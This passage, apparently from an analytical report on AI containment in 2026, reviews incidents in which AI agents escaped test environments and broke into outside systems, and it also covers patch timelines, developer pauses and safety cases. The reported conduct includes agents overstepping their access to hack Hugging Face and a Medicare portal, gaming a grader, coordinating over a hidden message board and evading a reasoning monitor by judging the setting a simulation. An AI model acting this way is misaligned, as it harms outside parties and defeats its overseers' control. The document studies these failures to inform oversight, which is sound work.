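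Incident lists also depend on what companies and evaluators choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, so the counts don't measure how often each company's agents misbehaved. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests, but listed only the ones it thought most interesting.

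### How serious were they?

A simple severity scale asks whether an agent crossed a boundary, whether it affected an outside party, whether it did harm, and whether anyone can reverse the harm. Harm here includes taking private data or credentials as well as destroying something. This gives four levels:

- Level 1: the agent crossed a boundary but affected nobody outside.
- Level 2: it affected an outside party, without known harm.
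- Level 3: it harmed an outside party, but the victim can repair the damage.
- Level 4: it did harm that nobody can undo.

| Case | Level | Known effect on outsiders | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents control an internal service, June and July | 1 | None | The service crashed and staff took it offline |
| AISI, July | 2 | Deceptive messages and malicious code sent to real people | A security alert, after three days |
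| Anthropic's internal research model | 3 | One company's application compromised | The model stopped |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | 3 | Code run on 15 systems, one company's credentials stolen | The registry removed the package |
| Hugging Face | 3, possibly 4 | Servers compromised, private code and data copied | Mostly, the agents' runs ended |
| Opus 4.7 | 3, possibly 4 | User data copied and records deleted | No safeguard; staff found it in old logs |

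Two of the placements are uncertain. A company can restore deleted records if it has a backup, and it can replace stolen credentials, but it can't be sure of recovering every copy of its data. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent, for example, copied some rows from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one.

Whether these cases were near misses depends on what counts as serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face was a real breach, and it was a near miss only compared with what the same agents might have done with worse aims, such as selling the data or shutting down the service.

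The scale also ranks cases by what happened, which can hide how bad they might have been. The institute's case is at level 2 because a maintainer was careful. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who used the project.

The last column of the table is the most direct evidence about containment. Of the five cases that affected outsiders, only the institute's ended because the organisation running the test noticed and stopped it. The Hugging Face attack faded a week before OpenAI's staff noticed it, because by the morning of 12 July many of the runs behind it had finished and the agents had found little that would help them fool the grader. The finished runs included those of all the coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified.

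### Simple mistakes or capable agents?

On one view, these were ordinary mistakes with simple fixes. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* notes that both companies put much of the blame on minor operational errors and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argued that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about attackers, and that long-established security fundamentals still determine the outcome.

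Anthropic's cases fit this view well. The models got in through basic weaknesses, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Developers can check every connection before a test, make sure that each task has a legitimate solution, tell agents which systems are off limits and watch the tests as they run. Anthropic checked its newer safeguards against the incidents and found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. The cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

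The opposing view is that capable agents will keep finding gaps, whichever ones people close. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its agents got out through flaws nobody had known about, and a day after testing restarted they had a new message board. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

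Some monitors also fail in a way that better engineering may not fix. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as a simulation, so the monitor detected no real harm.

OpenAI's failed repair was probably about two or three times as likely if capable agents keep finding gaps as it was if simple fixes are enough. As a rough starting point, suppose that repairs of this kind hold 90% of the time if simple fixes are enough, and 40% of the time if agents keep finding gaps. A failure is then six times as likely on the second view (60% against 10%). But OpenAI's leaders for incident response hadn't grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered, so staff were repairing a problem that they only partly understood. This made a failure quite likely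 on either view, which lowers the ratio.

Agents had got around OpenAI's controls by different routes in May, June and July, so the attack wasn't a one-off within the company. But these events happened at one company, around one internal service, and mostly involved one unusually persistent model. They are therefore weaker evidence about the rest of the industry than three escapes at three companies would be.

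The cases show that containment in 2026 was too weak for some of the agents inside it. They are much less convincing evidence that it was getting weaker. Anthropic discovered its January and April incidents only because OpenAI's July disclosure led it to look, so the cluster of announcements that summer partly reflects increased searching. The institute's case is better evidence of a change over time, because capability did outpace containment there. The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

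### Which data would decide

To choose between the two views, developers would have to sort each new incident by how the agent got out. If simple fixes are enough, incidents caused by open connections and faulty tasks should nearly disappear, and no other kind should replace them. If capable agents keep finding gaps, those incidents should still become rarer, but escapes through unknown flaws should become more common with each new model. A combined total could fall for a year even as these more worrying escapes increased.

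Developers would also need to publish how much work their agents do, ideally in hours with and without internet access, and rerun their new monitors on old logs.

A short period without incidents would be weak evidence that the rate had fallen. If a developer sees no incidents in a set of independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. It would take about 1.4 million comparable runs without an incident to show that Anthropic's rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level.

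Testing models with planted openings takes much less work. If a model uses an opening 30% of the time, a few hundred runs are enough to measure the rate to within about five percentage points. But models may recognise the setup. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do if the target were real. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Developers can check this separately by letting red teams of people and agents try to break out, and recording how many independent barriers they get through before someone stops them. If newer agents got through more barriers even after each round of repairs, that would be strong evidence that containment was falling behind.

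## How quickly are failures noticed, disclosed and repaired?

An agent that gets past every barrier does less damage if someone stops it quickly. Four intervals determine how long a failure lasts and how long its victims stay at risk:

- Start to detection ends when someone who can act learns of the failure.
- Detection to containment ends when the failure can do no further harm.
- Containment to disclosure ends when the people affected know about it.
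- Disclosure to full repair ends when they have undone the damage and closed the gap that allowed it.

A failure can be contained and reported before every party involved has noticed it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites insiders who say OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

### A race between harm and response

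People can get faster at responding and still fall behind, for example if the time an agent needs to cause serious harm halves every year while the time staff need to notice and stop it falls by only a quarter.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to cause serious harm | 20 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| Time needed to notice and stop it | 10 days | 7.5 days | 5.6 days |

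After two years, the staff are nearly twice as fast, but the harm now happens before they respond. Some parts of a response are also hard to speed up, because they depend on someone reading an inbox, coming back from a weekend or getting a committee to agree.

The first two intervals determine whether staff can stop this agent. The other two matter most when the agent has found a weakness that others could exploit, because the owner can't fix it without knowing about it.

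### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

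| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to detection by OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 days |
| Detection to OpenAI's email | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours |
| First reading to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. By August the intrusion had probably ended, but the flaw was still there, and exploiting it required no account or password.

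Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the breach only when the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of old training and evaluation runs. But disclosure was the clearest failure, because OpenAI already knew about the breach and could have sent a short warning at any point in those 29 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which collects press reports and company statements, reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A warning on 12 August would have let Services Australia start repairs about four weeks earlier.

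The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. These delays were short compared with OpenAI's, but they would have mattered a lot if an attacker had been using the flaw.

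OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal measures to a parliamentary committee in October. The next incident will provide better evidence of whether those measures work than his description did.

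### How long other incidents went unnoticed

| Incident in 2026 | Began | Responsible organisation noticed | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest known case | January | after 21 July | more than 24 weeks |
| Anthropic, spring case | April | after 21 July | more than 11 weeks |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 to 20 July | 8 to 9 days |
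| AI Security Institute | about 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

Disclosure can be much faster than it was in Australia. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, one day after linking the attack to its own agents. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* confirms the disclosure date.

Detection times in the table get shorter through the year partly because later incidents have had less time to go unnoticed. The longest delays come from searches of old logs, and an incident from late July couldn't have gone unnoticed for 24 weeks by August. The table also leaves out any incidents that nobody has found yet.

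Discovering old incidents also distorts the average detection time. Suppose a developer detects nine incidents after one day each, then searches its archive and finds one that is 180 days old. Its average detection time rises from 1 day to about 19, although its current monitoring hasn't worsened. The median stays at one day. A better measure is the share of deliberately staged failures that staff catch within an hour.

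### A repair for most of the web

PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell, and much of the web had to update at once. Under the right conditions, the flaws let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. AI helped researchers find them, though no AI agent had caused them. Organisations will depend on the same repair process if AI makes attacks easier.

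The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing an issue from an outside audit. At the time nobody knew how to turn the problem into a working attack. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The security team was small and needed consensus, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

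The security firm Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a severe attack based on the same problem on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. Mihail Kirov, who took part in the earlier audit, writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that his team had filed one flaw in this code as only a crash. The code hadn't changed in two years, but examining it had become much cheaper. Kirov's employer sells AI security tools and so benefits from this argument, but the foundation's dates support it.

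Calif found the attack in 12 days, but the maintainers took another 71 to release the fixes, eventually working through weekends. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) cites press reports that the repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Even if AI had found the attack instantly, the 83-day process would have been only about a seventh shorter.

The maintainers and the companies helping them kept the flaws secret until 20 October, when reference numbers for them began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack. Early the next day another security company, Chainguard, gave its customers the fix before the agreed time, which also let attackers study it. The foundation brought its own release forward by a day.

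Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*), and banks in Japan went offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). These shutdowns were mostly precautions, so they reflect how worried people were, not how many systems attackers had entered.

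### What attackers managed

Attackers were trying to use the flaws before the fixes came out. Amazon later traced attempts back to 17 October, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). On 21 October, the security company CrowdSec blocked a first attempt about three hours before the flaws appeared in the public register (CrowdSec, *PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026).

Successful break-ins took longer to appear. By 26 October a researcher had recorded 35, all on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a break-in at a real organisation by that afternoon, and two security companies had withdrawn earlier claims. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted more than 209,000 attempts on the company's sensors by 28 October. Only two succeeded, both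 that morning, against deliberately vulnerable machines.

Attempted attacks began before disclosure, while the first proven success came roughly five to seven days after it. Anyone tracking this indicator should measure the two separately, because attempts take almost no effort and increase with publicity.

There may be no known victims because defenders patched or blocked attacks in time, because the flaws were hard to exploit, or because victims did not notice or report a breach. German officials favoured the second explanation, saying the flaws were more complicated to exploit than expected. But this difficulty may protect systems only temporarily. The security company Trail of Bits had an unreleased attack that its chief executive said worked on ordinary production servers.

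### How many servers get the fix

A fix does not repair a server until somebody installs it. One analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 had versions too old for an official fix, and only 85,000 were on the newest release available before the emergency. These figures are rough because scans can't always determine a server's version. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

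A simple model shows why that half matters. Let u be the share of servers that nobody will ever patch, and h the time in which half of the others get the fix. After t days, the share still vulnerable is:

u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t ÷ h)

The patching speeds below are invented, and the top two rows use Cisco's estimate for u.

| Never patched | Half of the rest patched within | Still vulnerable after 7 days | Still vulnerable after 30 days |
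|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 days | 85% | 61% |
| 50% | 7 days | 75% | 53% |
| 25% | 14 days | 78% | 42% |

Doubling the speed of patching helps slightly more than halving the number of abandoned servers if attackers need a week, but less if they need a month. AI tools that write fixes faster would do little to protect abandoned servers, because nobody maintains them.

Some flaws also need a second repair because the first was incomplete. Two days after the October release, another flaw that could let attackers run code became public. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP was still preparing to fix it on 19 November. Later that day, PHP patched seven critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete October repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Fully repairing PHP2Shell therefore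 took at least 29 days from disclosure, even for operators who installed every update immediately.

PHP is only one case, so it can't show whether organisations in general are patching faster or slower. Its maintainers' indecision in 2024 also had little to do with the pace of AI.

### Releases that nobody can recall

Calif deleted its video, but copies were already circulating. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them either. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on its own computers, it can block some requests, add monitoring or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, it can publish a safer version, but the second interval, from detection to containment, never ends, because the company can't make anyone delete the old version or stop users from removing the safeguards from their copies.

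Defenders can still repair the systems that an open-weight model might attack, preferably before its release. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. When a closed model first shows a new ability, its developer can restrict who uses it, and defenders can use it to look for flaws. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use the ability without anyone's permission.

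When the lag shortens, the time left to install fixes shrinks by a larger percentage, because some repair work takes a fixed time. The PHP fixes took about 2.3 months to write. A lag of 8 months, the middle of the old range, leaves 5.7 months to install them, while a lag of 5.5 months, the middle of the new range, leaves 3.2. A 31% drop in the lag therefore cuts installation time by 44%.

A closed model first finished one of the institute's simulated company networks in April 2026, so by this estimate open-weight models should have reached that level between about August and November. Models beat the institute's hardest network in December 2026, and open-weight models should match them between about April and July 2027. If they take a year instead, defenders will have more time than the estimate suggests.

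Defenders may have less time to prepare than the lag, because criminals could steal a closed model or get around its safeguards, and because defenders can't prepare for an ability that a developer has not told them about. They may have more time than the lag for attacks on networks with alert defenders.

### AI on the defenders' side

AI gave defenders an advantage in the PHP case. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif worked with GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI sells that AI, but the dates are consistent with its claim, since the earliest known attack attempts came more than nine weeks after the August reports. The commentary site Popular AI (2026) adds in *PHP2Shell* that AI helped test the fixes and shortened the time to patch.

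AI also ended an argument among PHP's maintainers, who had spent months unable to choose between imperfect fixes for a danger that seemed theoretical. After three teams showed how serious the danger was, the maintainers made the repair their top priority and finished it in ten weeks. By this measure, AI sped up the repair as well as the discovery, even though people still worked on every patch.

Faster discovery of flaws creates more work for the people who fix them. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team disclosed 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check and group reports, but a person still makes every decision. If reports double while the number of skilled maintainers stays the same, real flaws may go unfixed for longer.

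AI clearly speeds up the discovery of flaws, but the evidence that it speeds up the whole recovery process comes mostly from this one case. Better evidence would be shorter times between private reports and working fixes across many software projects, with no rise in the share of fixes that need a second attempt.

### Which trends would show recovery gaining

For AI incidents, developers would have to publish the start and end dates of all four intervals. Recovery would be improving relative to agents' ability to do harm if the time to detect and stop staged failures fell faster than the time agents need to do harm in the same tests. Disclosure would be easier to speed up, since a developer could send affected organisations a short warning within a day or two and the full account later. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting.

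For software, the most useful figure is the share of exposed servers that already have the fix when attackers first succeed against real targets. Public trackers such as Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* provide part of this by showing how many servers run affected versions each day. If the share rose from one major flaw to the next, repair would be getting faster relative to exploitation. The figure would have to include abandoned servers, because leaving them out could make patching look almost complete while half the vulnerable servers remained unpatched.

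The lag of open-weight models limits the time available for repair before they match the most capable models. If that lag keeps shrinking, defenders will gain time only if the time needed to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes shrinks faster. That process currently has no clear end, because many of the servers will probably never get the fix.

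## What does it show when developers restrict, delay or withhold models?

A developer can give defenders more time to fix flaws by withholding a capable new model from the public. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back and delayed some training. These decisions are hard to interpret because a company might make them when its safeguards have fallen behind, when its safeguards have just worked, or when it has a business reason to wait.

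### Forms of restriction

| Form | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users | Access for the general public | Use by approved customers and by staff |
| Blocked abilities | Some requests, such as help with cyberattacks | All other use |
| Internal use only | All use by outsiders | Use by staff, including for AI research |
| Delayed release | Outside use, until a date or a condition | Testing and internal use |
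| Delayed or paused training | Work on a future model | Use of existing models, and usually other research |

Withholding a model from the public guards against misuse but does little about an agent that causes trouble inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI set an early precedent in February 2019, when it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It then released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

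### What the companies did in 2026

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company said it wanted to release equally capable models more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, but blocked some of its abilities. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, although it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. It used software to monitor for dangerous requests and let security professionals apply for fuller access.

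On 7 August OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the next level, "Critical". A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The tests were inconclusive, and the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress, quotes OpenAI as saying that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release.

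Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what the company had stopped. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold until smaller runs gave more evidence of alignment, and many Astra jobs were waiting for more secure environments.

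OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run that used tools. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something suspicious. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff had let a test continue after an alert. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

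Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic has delayed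 its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

### Amodei's case for pacing

The pacing Amodei proposed in September would let training continue. In November he wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

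His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of progress. Under one proposal, a longer version of Anthropic's wait, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. This is meant to prevent a cycle in which each model builds the next faster than people can check it.

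Anthropic is acting voluntarily and hopes others will follow. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract recruits who care about them, and that competitors then copy those practices to avoid losing staff. But *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

### How much time do the delays buy?

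Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might speed up its own development, forecasts that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

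This estimate assumes that research and development continue while the training run is delayed. The run can then use all the better methods that researchers find in those weeks. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls these unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. The overhang is one reason annawang prefers delaying the use of new models inside a company to delaying training.

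The same forecasters expect more from a waiting period, provided companies keep to it throughout the takeoff, when AI increasingly automates AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
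|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
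| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait on every new model can cause a total delay of more than 14 days, because each slower step also delays the next. The total still isn't large, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

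Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to Gould and Bostock, his current proposals would not provide that much time. Even the 60-day wait gains only about a third of a year.

These figures are speculative, since nobody has observed a takeoff. The agreement between the two sets of estimates adds little support, because both come from the same model. The AI Futures Project also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to emphasise how little smaller measures achieve. But Lifland says the estimate of 2 to 3 days is probably slightly low, and he treats even the 14-day wait as worthwhile. For the longer wait, he makes the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

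If the forecast is right, Anthropic's decision gives the company six more weeks to improve its security and alignment before one training run, but only two or three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive. The six weeks still matter if the next model would otherwise be poorly aligned or easy to steal. The delay is therefore better evidence about the safeguards around one model than about whether capabilities are outpacing safeguards overall.

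### Inadequate safeguards

The simplest explanation for a restriction is that the safeguards aren't good enough. Anthropic gave this reason, saying its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it thought more capable models required. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence, because the Hugging Face incident had already exposed the weakness. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Yet it had halted some of its research immediately after the incident, and many Astra jobs didn't meet its new security standard.

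Even a frank admission like this describes how strong the safeguards are, not how quickly they are improving. Anthropic may have restricted models because it raised its standards, in which case its classifiers could have been improving the whole time.

If companies are holding models back because safeguards are inadequate, they are likely to miss their own deadlines or find further failures during the hold. They might also lower the standard to end the restriction. Johnson reports that Anthropic could extend its pretraining delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. One extension might only reflect caution, but extensions for several models in a row would suggest that safeguards were taking longer to catch up.

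### Safeguards working as designed

A hold can also mean that a company found a problem in time and followed its own rules. Fortune reports that OpenAI's safety framework had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold. Its decision about Astra is evidence that at least part of the framework worked. The decision also proved well founded. In December, after Astra models beat the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, the institute said the result supported the Critical rating.

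But the framework worked only because OpenAI acted before it had a clear measurement. If it had waited for proof that Astra was dangerous, it might have acted too late. The hold was therefore a success for OpenAI's procedures, but it also suggests that OpenAI was struggling to set an upper limit on the model's abilities through testing.

Anthropic's delay of a training run in November fits this explanation less well, because no published rule required it. The company had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios notes that it withdrew the promise in February, nine months before the delay. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on. The delay shows that the company was willing to slow down, but not that anything would oblige it to do so again.

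If safeguards are working as designed, a restriction should end when a named safeguard passes a named test, and the company should apply the same rule to its next model. OpenAI released a later version of Astra, GPT-6.2, to the public in mid-November. Because the Critical cyber capability had not gone away, evidence that safeguards had improved enough to contain it would be a strong result for the framework. Arguments that a model is safe to release need that kind of evidence.

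### Commercial motives

A company may also restrict a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, wants publicity, or fears that competitors will copy the model by training their own on its answers. Better security for model weights is similarly ambiguous, because it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals but also protects one of the company's most valuable assets.

The timing of Anthropic's announcement invites suspicion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had gone public 11 days earlier, after raising a record $81 billion. It also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that its shares rose about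 8% in early trading that day. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to be costly, but a few hours of trading can't show why Amodei chose it.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to use its chips for post-training anyway, in which case the delay would be part of its normal cycle. Another commenter noted that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical employees. The transfers are evidence against publicity being the only motive, since the announcement would have attracted attention without them.

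Anthropic's past behaviour doesn't settle what its decisions to restrict, delay or withhold models show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the company sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that other decisions are forced on it in ways outsiders may not see.

A restriction with a commercial motive should end when more chips become available or a rival releases a similar model, even if the safeguards haven't changed. A company trying to save computing power should also be willing to serve the customers who pay most, while one trying to protect the public should give priority to those who can repair important software, even if they pay less.

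### What would separate the explanations

More than one explanation may be true, and the companies' statements rarely show how much each mattered. The conditions for ending a restriction are more informative.

| Restriction | What would end it | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment | Smaller runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI's paused Astra jobs | Meeting the new security standard | Astra jobs that already met it |
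| Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | Access to existing models |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Satisfactory progress, in January at the earliest | Other research |
| Anthropic's use of a new model to improve later ones | The passing of 14 days | Research with earlier models |

The first four depend at least partly on safeguards, which fits a safety motive better than a purely commercial one. But the company decides what "better" and "satisfactory" mean. If it published a pass mark for the classifiers, outsiders could tell whether it had met, changed or ignored its standard. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who include staff from METR and SecureBio, could check results that the company can't safely publish.

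The 14-day wait is easier to verify but less closely tied to safety, because it ends after two weeks whatever the tests find. If the clock starts with an early version of a model, the wait could also end before the final version exists. annawang suggests starting the clock when the developer gives an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights. The auditor could later check that the model in use matches the hash.

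A company's own use of a model it restricts also helps show its motive. A company that fears only misuse by customers can reasonably let its staff keep using the model. If it says it fears losing control of the model, unrestricted internal use would contradict that reason, and using the model at full speed to build a successor would suggest that the company mainly wanted to keep an advantage. Anthropic's limits on staff use of one frontier model support a safety motive because they slowed the company's own work.

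The number of restrictions is a poor indicator by itself, because a company that doesn't look for dangerous abilities has no reason to withhold anything. A better indicator is how long developers delay each successive model until the same standard of protection is in place.

Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and can prepare safeguards for only one model at a time. If the safeguards take three months, every model waits three months and no backlog forms. If they take five, the first model waits five months, the second six and the third seven. That steady increase, unlike a long but constant wait, would show that the company was building models faster than it could make them safe.

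A company could hide an increase in waiting times by lowering its standard for release, or create one by raising that standard. To make the waits comparable, it would have to publish the standard for each model and the dates its hold began and ended.

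## What do safety cases show, and how would their failure be seen?

A developer that lifts a restriction needs a reason to think the model is now safe enough. A safety case sets out that reason. It consists of a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, an argument for that claim, evidence for the steps of the argument, and assumptions that the evidence doesn't test.

Suppose a company wants to give the public access to a model that knows a lot of biology. It could make either of these cases:

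| | Case based on inability | Case based on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A year of public access won't materially help a novice make a biological weapon | The same |
| Argument | The model can't give novices the help they lack | The model may be able to help, but filters would stop it |
| Evidence | In a laboratory trial, novices with the model did no better than novices with only the internet | In tests, the filters blocked 99% of attempts to get such help |
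| Assumptions | The trial resembled the real task and drew out the model's full ability | The filters cover all use, and real attackers are no better than the testers |

The evidence in a safety case can be sound while an assumption is false. Suppose tests correctly show that filters stop 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, and the safety case assumes that the filters cover all use. If people make 1,000 serious attempts a year, 10 succeed. But if 5% of use bypasses the filters by mistake, 50 attempts meet no filter and about 10 of the rest get through. About 60 attempts then succeed, six times as many, although the 99% figure is still correct.

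rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

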